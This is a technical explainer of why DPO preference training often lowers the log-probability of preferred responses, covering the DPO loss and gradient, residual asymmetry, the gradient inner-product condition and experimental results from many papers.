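# Why preference training lowers the probability of preferred responses: gradient asymmetry, the squeezing effect and embedding similarity

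## The DPO loss and the falling probability of preferred responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, where a person or another model has judged $y^+$ to be better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score highly on it. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Developers still use DPO. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the *Index SLM Technical Report*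 (2026) describes one with over 100,000 pairs.

Preference training often makes both preferred and rejected responses less likely, although one would expect it to make preferred responses more likely. To understand how this can happen, we need to know what the probability of a response is and what the DPO loss measures.

### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a vector, the hidden embedding of that context. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding, and the inner product of the two vectors is that token's logit: a raw score for the token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum over the vocabulary:

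$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. Because the probabilities sum to one, a token can gain probability only if others lose it, and a token can lose probability even if its own logit doesn't change.

A response is a sequence of tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

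$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

For whole responses, these sums are large negative numbers. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −100. A drop of just 10 in log-probability makes a response about 22,000 times less likely.

### Where the reference model and the pairs come from

DPO usually follows supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses by raising their log-probability token by token. Developers then freeze one copy of the finetuned model as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and train another copy with DPO. The DPO loss measures how much the log-probability of each response has changed relative to the reference model.

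In the original DPO recipe, the model writes two responses to each prompt and people label the better one. Responses sampled from the model being trained are on-policy. Many developers instead use off-policy responses, which people or other models have written. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommended first running SFT on the preferred responses to bring the reference model closer to the data. Off-policy responses can be very unlikely under the model when training starts. In the safety data for Index SLM, for example, refusals written by people had low probability under the SFT model, and training the model on them made it refuse too much and forget other abilities. The developers switched to refusals that the model had generated.

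### The loss and its gradient

The derivation of DPO starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best model for a given reward has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

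$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues then assumed the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Under it, a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. In the difference of rewards $Z(x)$ cancels, because it depends on the prompt alone. That makes the method cheap, as nobody can compute a sum over all responses. It also removes from the formula the only term in which the other responses appeared. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

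$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The margin $\Delta$ is how much more the log-probability of the preferred response has risen, relative to the reference model, than the log-probability of the rejected response. Training minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over the dataset.

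The gradient has a simple shape, which Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, write out in full. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and $g^-$ that of the rejected response's. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -c\,\big[g^+ - g^-\big], \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) > 0.$$

A training step moves the parameters against this gradient. The step has two parts, one that on its own would raise the log-probability of the preferred response and one that on its own would lower the log-probability of the rejected response. The second part is called the negative gradient. The log-probabilities under the reference model are constants, so they drop out of the bracket and affect only the size of $c$.

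The coefficient $c$ scales the update from each pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting that Index SLM also uses, $c$ is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to about 0.012 when the margin reaches 20, so the pair then contributes little, and rises to about 0.088 if the margin reaches $-20$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. But $c$ multiplies the push up on the preferred response and the push down on the rejected one equally, so it cannot by itself make a step favor either response.

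The parameter $\beta$ was introduced to weight the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the usual advice is that a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, pointed out that $\beta$ also sets the size of the training steps, since $c$ is $\beta/2$ when training begins. He trained a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters at four values of $\beta$ with a fixed learning rate and plain gradient descent. The initial gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The distance from the reference model, measured by KL divergence per token, was 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, as the usual advice would predict, but at still smaller values the model hardly moved. Adaptive optimizers, which most developers use, partly hide the effect on step size.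 $\beta$ enters the loss only as a multiplier of the margin, and no value of it sets a lower bound on the probability of the preferred response.

### Why the loss permits a fall

Suppose that both responses start with a log-probability of −100, and that training lowers the preferred one to −110 and the rejected one to −130. The margin grows from 0 to 20 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. Yet the preferred response is now $e^{10}$ times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the two had moved to −90 and −110, because it depends only on the margin.

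Two papers from 2026 attribute the problem to this missing constraint. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes an extra term that conserves the total probability of the two responses in a pair. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss can be derived from a weaker version of the RLHF problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. That version does not penalize shifting probability to responses outside the dataset, so the DPO loss alone cannot guarantee the protection that the original penalty was meant to give.

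The DPO loss allows the probability of the preferred response to fall, but this doesn't explain why it falls. The loss equally allows it to rise, and every training step includes a push to raise it. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues described the update as increasing the likelihood of preferred responses, which is the natural reading of the gradient. If the probability still falls, the reason must be how this push interacts with the push to lower the rejected response, since both act on the same parameters.

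### First observations

Several groups reported the fall in 2024, with Pal and colleagues among the first. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) credits them with the observation and reports the same fall in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. When SFT came before DPO, preferred and rejected responses both lost log-probability while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the preferred responses stayed above their starting level. The paper also argues, from the average log-ratio under the reference model, that a decline should be expected.

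Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, they had Llama-2-70B-Chat write solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and paired correct solutions with wrong ones. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of the correct solutions, and lowered it more when the model had first gone through SFT on those solutions. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the likelihood of the preferred response reversed the trend. After one round of training, the model with the extra term solved 73.1% of the test problems, against 61.8% for standard DPO on the same pairs. This suggests that the fall in log-probability may hurt accuracy, but the extra term changes the whole course of training, so the comparison cannot show that the fall caused the lower score.

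Any explanation must also account for cases where the probability of preferred responses rises. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar and colleagues report that the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm dataset. When they trained Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback dataset, the log-probabilities of preferred responses rose and only those of rejected responses fell. They suspected that the responses in an UltraFeedback pair differ more in meaning, because they often come from models of unequal ability, and that a larger model can better separate them. The two runs differ in both model and data, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. In a small artificial problem where they varied only the amount of data, the probability of preferred responses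 rose when there were few prompts and fell when there were many.

### Likelihood displacement, benign and catastrophic

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon the name likelihood displacement and a definition. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after preference training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and suppose that the training has reduced the loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

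$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) < \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x).$$

The inequality compares averages, so some preferred responses may become more probable even when the dataset as a whole shows displacement. The definition for a single pair is the same but without the average. The starting point is the model just before preference training, usually after SFT. If the SFT data included the preferred responses, part of a later fall in their probability may only reverse the increase from SFT.

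Displacement is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. Both kinds occurred in their simplest experiments, which used one prompt and single-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants of "Yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Catastrophic displacement also occurs with full-length responses. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, the share of them it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

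A recent training log shows the ordinary course of displacement. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a model of 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements on how helpful and harmless an assistant's replies are. They recorded the log-probabilities of whole responses, averaged over the pairs:

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
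|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The rejected responses fell by 178.0 and the preferred ones by 61.1, about a third as much. More than half of the preferred responses' drop came in the first 100 passes through the data, and the remaining 900 added 27.8. This slowdown is expected from a coefficient $c$ that shrinks as the margin grows. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far from normal practice (Index SLM trained for one pass), so we can infer little about a typical run from the size of the drop. The drop is still informative because it occurred even though Sasaki and Sato started from the published GPT-2 model with no SFT stage.

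The log covers only the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt. When Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on data from the same source, they also tracked the model's most likely output. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the most likely output rose by 5.85.

An explanation of likelihood displacement therefore has to cover why the preferred response becomes less probable even though every update includes a term that pushes its probability up, and which responses gain the probability it loses.

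## Whether the rejected response dominates the DPO update

The simplest explanation for the falling probability of preferred responses is that DPO pushes the rejected response down harder than it pushes the preferred response up. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) derived a version of this claim from the DPO loss in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, and later papers built training methods on it. The derivation is correct, but it describes how the loss changes with the probabilities of the two responses, whereas training changes the model's parameters.

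### The ratio of the two derivatives

Feng and colleagues write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the factors by which the probabilities of the two responses have changed relative to the reference model:

$$x_1 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The margin is then $\log(x_1/x_2)$, and the loss for one pair becomes

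$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}.$$

Its two partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta x_2^\beta}{x_1\,(x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta x_2^{\beta-1}}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}.$$

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2/x_1$ times the size of the derivative with respect to $x_2$. Suppose that training has doubled the probability of the preferred response ($x_1 = 2$) and cut that of the rejected response to 40% of its old value ($x_2 = 0.4$). With $\beta = 0.1$, the derivatives are about −0.023 and 0.115, so the one for the preferred response is one fifth the size of the other. This ratio shrinks as training separates the two responses further.

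Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses quickly but to produce good ones slowly, and that it depends heavily on the SFT before it. They plotted the gradient against the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses and found that its size and direction vary with both. If the model initially gives both responses a low probability, the gradient mostly lowers the probability of the rejected one. If both probabilities start high, the gradient is small and the model learns slowly. They left experiments to future work.

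The conclusion about SFT does not follow from the ratio $x_2/x_1$. DPO normally starts with the model equal to the reference model, so $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ for every pair, however good or bad the SFT was. Feng and colleagues set the reference probabilities to 1 in their plot, which turns the axes into plain probabilities. The ratio of the derivatives with respect to these probabilities is $\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, which does depend on the SFT, but either derivative can be the larger one. If people wrote the preferred response and the model wrote the rejected one, the preferred response is often less likely and so has the larger derivative.

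### Why the choice of coordinates matters

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is negative everywhere, so each step of gradient descent would raise $x_1$ if training could adjust $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly. Feng and colleagues' result can explain why the preferred response's probability rises slowly, but not why it falls.

The imbalance also disappears when we measure the same change in log-probabilities. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $\log x_1$ is $x_1$ times the derivative with respect to $x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$:

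$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log x_1} = -c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log x_2} = +c$$

Here $c$ is the coefficient from the DPO gradient. In the example, $2 \times 0.023$ and $0.4 \times 0.115$ both give 0.046.

A training step adjusts the parameters $\theta$, not either set of coordinates directly. The gradient of $x_1$ with respect to $\theta$ is $x_1 g^+$, and its factor of $x_1$ cancels the $x_1$ in the denominator of Feng and colleagues' derivative. The same happens with $x_2$, which leaves the update $c\,[g^+ - g^-]$ that Mouiche and Bahi write out. The ratio $x_2/x_1$ has no effect on this update. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) propose a method to correct the imbalance, but they acknowledge that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities.

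Other versions of the argument have the same weakness. *InfoPO* (2025) notes that the DPO gradient multiplies the gradient of each probability by the reciprocal of that probability, and this reciprocal grows without limit as the rejected response becomes unlikely. But the gradient of a probability shrinks in proportion to the probability, and the product of the two is the gradient of the log-probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the dominance of the rejected response to the concavity of the logarithm. Lowering a probability from 0.10 to 0.05 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 changes it by 0.41. This comparison assumes equal steps in probability, which DPO does not require.

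Feng and colleagues also assume that $x_1$ rises above 1 during training, but in likelihood displacement it drops below 1. Their inequality still holds, because $x_2 < x_1$ requires only a positive margin. If the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the rejected one's by 30, the ratio $x_2/x_1$ is $e^{-20}$. By this measure, the push on the preferred response is about two billionths of the push on the rejected one, but $g^+$ and $g^-$ still have equal weight in the parameter update.

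### The asymmetry that remains at the logits

Equal weights do not mean equal pushes, since $g^+$ and $g^-$ can differ in length. Part of the difference is easy to calculate at the logits. For a target token $y$ and a next-token distribution $p$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z} = e_y - p,$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in the place of token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. This difference between the target and the model's distribution is the residual. For a preferred token, the update adds a multiple of the residual to the logits, which raises the target and lowers every other token in proportion to its probability. For a rejected token, it subtracts a multiple.

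*ProFit* (2026), a paper on SFT, gives the length of the residual:

$$\lVert e_y - p \rVert = \sqrt{(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{v \neq y} p_v^2}$$

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) proves that this length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. It is therefore at most 0.14 for a token with probability 0.9. It is about 1.35, more than nine times as long, for a token with probability 0.001 when another token has probability 0.9.

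Successful training creates such a difference. Suppose that a preferred and a rejected token both start at probability 0.5, each in its own context with a single rival token. Both residuals then have length 0.71. When the preferred token has risen to 0.9 and the rejected one has fallen to 0.1, the lengths are 0.14 and 1.27, so the update pushes the logits nine times as hard on the rejected side. Most of this gap comes from the preferred residual shrinking, since the rejected residual cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, twice its initial length. Meanwhile, the coefficient $c$ shrinks for both.

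In both preferred and rejected responses, less likely tokens have larger residuals. A preferred response full of unlikely tokens therefore starts out with large residuals. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that even within one response, a few tokens can outweigh the rest. The absolute values of a residual's entries sum to $2(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the token's probability. This sum is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.8 for a token with probability 0.1, so the less likely token contributes as much as ninety of the more likely ones. *GAW-PO* rescales the preferred tokens to remove this effect.

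Yang and colleagues tested whether the pattern in the logits also holds for the parameters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. The gradient that a token contributed to all parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p_y$. Updating the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating on those likely tokens did. Although GRPO differs from DPO, the gradient of a token's log-probability is the same in both.

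This asymmetry still cannot make a preferred response less likely without further help. At the point where two responses first differ, both tokens have the same context and the same distribution $p$. The residuals enter the update with opposite signs, so $p$ cancels:

$$(e_{y^+} - p) - (e_{y^-} - p) = e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$$

The update pushes the preferred token's logit by +1 and the rejected token's logit by −1, whatever their probabilities. For single-token responses this is the entire push, and on its own it would always raise the preferred token's probability. But in Razin and colleagues' experiment with "Yes" and "No", the preferred "Yes" lost nearly all its probability. Unequal residuals can't explain this, because they cancel in that experiment. In longer responses, the contexts differ once the responses diverge, but each preferred token's own term still pushes only in its favor. The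 push against the rejected response must reach the preferred one through their shared parameters.

### 3D-Properties: derivation and measurements

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) include the dominance of the rejected response in a wider account. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, a degradation of training into merely suppressing that response, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. As the rejected response's probability goes to zero, the derivative for the preferred response vanishes, while the one for the rejected response grows without limit. They infer that the preferred response loses its support and becomes less likely along with the rejected one, because the two share many tokens and patterns. The derivatives alone do not imply this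 fall, which comes from the assumption that the responses are similar.

In an appendix, they take the derivatives with respect to the logits of single tokens. The same factor then multiplies the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses, and it approaches zero as the rejected response's probability does. They concede that DPO may therefore be stable for a single token, but they argue, without a derivation, that the problem returns over a whole sequence.

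The first experiment used a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred responses gained probability and then lost it, while the unseen responses gained. The effect was mildest when the preferred and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12, which was meant to represent on-policy data. Starting probabilities of 0.02 represented off-policy data.

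They then trained Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The preferred responses were either the 33B model's own solutions or the reference solutions from the dataset. The rejected ones came either from the 33B model or from the weaker Qwen1.5-7B. The 13B model trained on the same responses, so for it they were on-policy only approximately. The table gives the average log-probability per token before and after DPO:

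| Model | Source of preferred | Source of rejected | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.918 → −0.968 | −0.939 → −0.998 |
| 13B | Dataset | Baichuan2 | −1.678 → −1.627 | −0.924 → −1.229 |
| 13B | Baichuan2 | Qwen | −0.946 → −0.879 | −1.711 → −1.885 |
| 13B | Dataset | Qwen | −1.747 → −1.662 | −1.711 → −1.827 |
| 33B | Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 |
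| 33B | Dataset | Baichuan2 | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 |
| 33B | Baichuan2 | Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 |
| 33B | Dataset | Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 |

These numbers fit poorly with the idea that a steep drop in the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred one's. For both models, the preferred responses fell only when both responses came from Baichuan2, and in those runs the rejected responses fell least. In the 33B run with Qwen's rejected responses and Baichuan2's own preferred ones, the rejected responses fell by 0.31 per token and the preferred ones hardly changed.

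The residuals predict somewhat better which response moves further. Rejected responses moved much further than preferred ones when they were much less likely. When the preferred responses were much less likely, they moved further in the 33B model, gaining 0.158 while the rejected responses lost 0.073. The 13B model did not fit this pattern. With responses from the same two sources, the preferred ones gained only 0.051 and the rejected ones lost 0.306.

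The runs that lowered the probability of the preferred responses also gave the best results. GPT-4 gave full marks to 25.7% of the 33B model's solutions before DPO, 29.9% after training on the model's own responses, and between 28.2% and 29.2% after training on the other datasets. The 13B model improved from 6.0% to 7.9% when the 33B model supplied both the preferred and rejected responses, and got worse with the other three datasets. Yan and colleagues attribute the better results to the slow decline in the probability of the rejected responses. Whatever the cause, the small decline for the preferred responses did no visible harm in these runs.

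They also tried to slow the decline directly with Flex-DPO, a variant that uses separate values of $\beta$ for the preferred and rejected responses. With 0.1 for the preferred response and 0.08 for the rejected one, the 33B model got full marks on 30.1% of 2,000 test problems instead of 29.9%, a difference of four problems. On a second mathematics test, the score rose from 80.2% to 81.2%. On poem writing, performance declined again when the value for the rejected response went below 0.08.

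### Does rebalancing help?

If the imbalance caused DPO's problems, correcting it should help, and several groups have tried. *SGDPO* (2025) starts from Feng and colleagues' ratio. Ma, Shi and colleagues call the imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Their theory gives each response one score and assumes that the gradients of different scores have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. Under these assumptions, by their first theorem, DPO raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected score by the same amount, so the imbalance they describe exists only in the probabilities. Also, if the gradients are perpendicular, changing one response's score does not change another's.

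Their method, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the preferred log-ratio in the loss by a weight $\lambda$ and the rejected one by $1-\lambda$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}.$$

If the preferred response has a log-probability of −100 and the rejected response −130, their weights are 0.57 and 0.43, a ratio of about 1.3. Making the derivatives with respect to the two probabilities equal would require a ratio of $e^{30}$, about ten trillion.

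Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the SafeRLHF dataset and scored its answers with separate models for helpfulness and harmfulness. Balanced-DPO raised the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered the harmfulness score from −1.94 to −4.13. On the HH dataset, helpfulness rose less, from 1.38 to 1.45, and harmfulness fell less, from −2.98 to −3.81. A simpler variant had done best on an artificial problem with 20 prompts and 20 responses, but on the language model it was unstable and scored slightly worse than DPO.

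These gains on SafeRLHF are large, but the design does not isolate the effect of the balance between the two weights. The weights add up to 1, whereas in DPO each side has a weight of 1. When $\lambda$ is one half, Balanced-DPO is identical to DPO with half the $\beta$, and changing $\beta$ alone can alter the results. The scores also measure answer quality, not whether the preferred responses stopped losing probability.

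Chen and colleagues controlled for $\beta$ much better. AdaDPO multiplies the coefficient of the preferred response by $x_1/x_2$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient, which makes Feng and colleagues' two derivatives equal. For long responses the factor becomes enormous. For example, a margin of 20 gives $e^{20}$, or 485 million. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the factor from average log-probabilities per token and cap it at 2. With the same margin and two responses of 200 tokens, the factor is then 1.1.

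Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with AdaDPO and with DPO, using 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 queries, AdaDPO had the higher win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations after correction for answer length, and in 9 without it. Its best length-corrected rate was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, AdaDPO's best score was lower than DPO's, 41.5% against 42.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The two were practically equal on MT-Bench.

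Their test of the cap bears more directly on the theory. At $\beta = 0.01$, the length-corrected win rate fell from 44.2% with a cap of 2 to 38.4% with a cap of 5 and 34.9% with a cap of 10. A looser cap lets the factor come closer to its full value, so the win rate should have risen if equal derivatives were the right target. A little extra weight on the preferred response seems useful, but the balance that the derivation calls for makes the model worse. Chen and colleagues treat imbalance and likelihood displacement as separate problems and leave AdaDPO's effect on displacement to future work.

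Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, did measure that effect for another method, RC-DPO, which Wei Chen, Yubing Wu and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. RC-DPO measures the lengths of the gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$ on part of the output layer during training and rescales the two sides to make them equal. It thus corrects an imbalance in the parameter update itself. Cai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems, with correct solutions by GPT-4o as preferred responses and incorrect solutions from three different models as rejected ones. They then recorded how the log-probability of whole preferred responses had changed on 512 fixed prompts, and how many of 5,000 new problems the model solved at the first attempt:

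| Source of rejected responses | Change in preferred, DPO | Change in preferred, RC-DPO | Solved, DPO | Solved, RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (3B) | −10.2 | −5.9 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Original 14B model | −8.2 | −5.7 | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| 14B model after SFT | −6.8 | −11.7 | 63.3% | 62.2% |

Equalizing the gradients reduced the fall in the preferred responses' probability by 42% with rejected responses from the 3B model and by 31% with those from the original 14B model, so the size of the rejected gradient matters. But even in the best case, more than 80% of the preferred responses still became less likely. With rejected responses from the model after SFT, RC-DPO made the fall worse. Those responses were the most likely under the model at the start of training and had the smallest average gradient, so the method may have scaled the preferred gradient down to match.

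Cai and colleagues also compared the average gradients of rejected responses from six models at the start of DPO, with the preferred responses held fixed. The rejected responses from the 0.5-billion-parameter model were the least likely and had the largest average gradient, 3.15, compared with 1.56 for those from the model after SFT. Yet the preferred responses fell least when paired with them, by 6.7. They fell by 10.9 when paired with rejected responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had an average gradient of 2.12. The size of the rejected gradient cannot explain this difference, but its direction relative to the preferred gradient might.

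## When an update lowers the preferred response: the gradient inner product condition

Whether a small DPO step on a single pair raises or lowers the probability of the preferred response depends on the relative lengths of the gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$ and on the angle between them. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived the rule in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and called the underlying effect gradient entanglement.

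### The change in each log-probability

A step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\delta\theta = \eta c\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

If the step is small, the log-probability of a response changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with $\delta\theta$. This first-order approximation treats the log-probability as a straight line over the length of the step. It gives

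$$\delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\big),$$

$$\delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \lVert g^-\rVert^2\big).$$

In the first line, $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ measures how much pushing up the preferred response raises its probability, and $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ measures how much pushing down the rejected response also lowers the preferred one. If the inner product is zero, neither push affects the other response. If it is larger than $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, the preferred response loses probability.

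Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin changes by $\eta c\,\lVert g^+ - g^-\rVert^2$, which is never negative. This leaves three possible outcomes, apart from borderline cases:

| Inner product $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Below both $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls |
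| Above $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | Rises | Rises |

The inner product equals the two lengths multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The preferred response therefore falls exactly when

$$\cos(g^+, g^-) > \frac{\lVert g^+\rVert}{\lVert g^-\rVert}.$$

Suppose that $g^+$ has length 1 and $g^-$ has length 2. At a cosine of 0.6 the inner product is 1.2. In units of $\eta c$, the preferred response changes by $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and the rejected one by $1.2 - 4 = -2.8$. Both fall, but the margin grows by 2.6. At a cosine of 0.3 the inner product is 0.6, so the preferred response rises by 0.4 and the rejected one falls by 3.4. The preferred response falls whenever the cosine is above 0.5.

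If the two gradients have the same length, the preferred response's probability can't fall, because a cosine never exceeds 1. If the gradients are perpendicular, the probability rises however long the rejected gradient is. Displacement thus requires the rejected gradient to be longer than the preferred one and sufficiently aligned with it. This could explain why the rejected responses with the largest gradients did the least harm in Cai and colleagues' experiment, if those gradients were less aligned with the preferred ones.

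Updates on a pair can also switch from raising the preferred response's probability to lowering it during training, as the preferred residual shrinks and the rejected one grows. In the earlier example, the residuals start at equal length and end at 0.14 and 1.27. If the gradients changed in the same proportion, the cosine above which the preferred response's probability falls would drop from 1 to about 0.11.

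### Changing the weights of the two gradients

Many losses besides DPO reward a larger margin. Their updates have the form $w^+ g^+ - w^- g^-$, with positive weights that depend on the loss. Yuan and colleagues generalised the condition to these losses. The preferred response falls when

$$g^+\!\cdot g^- > \frac{w^+}{w^-}\,\lVert g^+\rVert^2,$$

and the rejected response rises when

$$g^+\!\cdot g^- > \frac{w^-}{w^+}\,\lVert g^-\rVert^2.$$

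In DPO both weights equal $c$, so the ratio $w^+/w^-$ is 1. A higher ratio makes the preferred response's probability less likely to fall, but it also makes the rejected response's probability more likely to rise. In the example with lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the preferred response's probability rises if the ratio is above 1.2, and the rejected response's probability falls if the ratio is below about 3.3.

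Yuan and colleagues compared DPO with several of its variants by training Mistral-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of judgements on summaries of Reddit posts:

| Loss | Ratio $w^+/w^-$ | Preferred responses in training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO | 1 | Fell |
| SPPO | Above 1 | Rose |
| CPO, DPOP, RRHF, SLiC-HF | Raised by an extra term for the preferred response | Rose |
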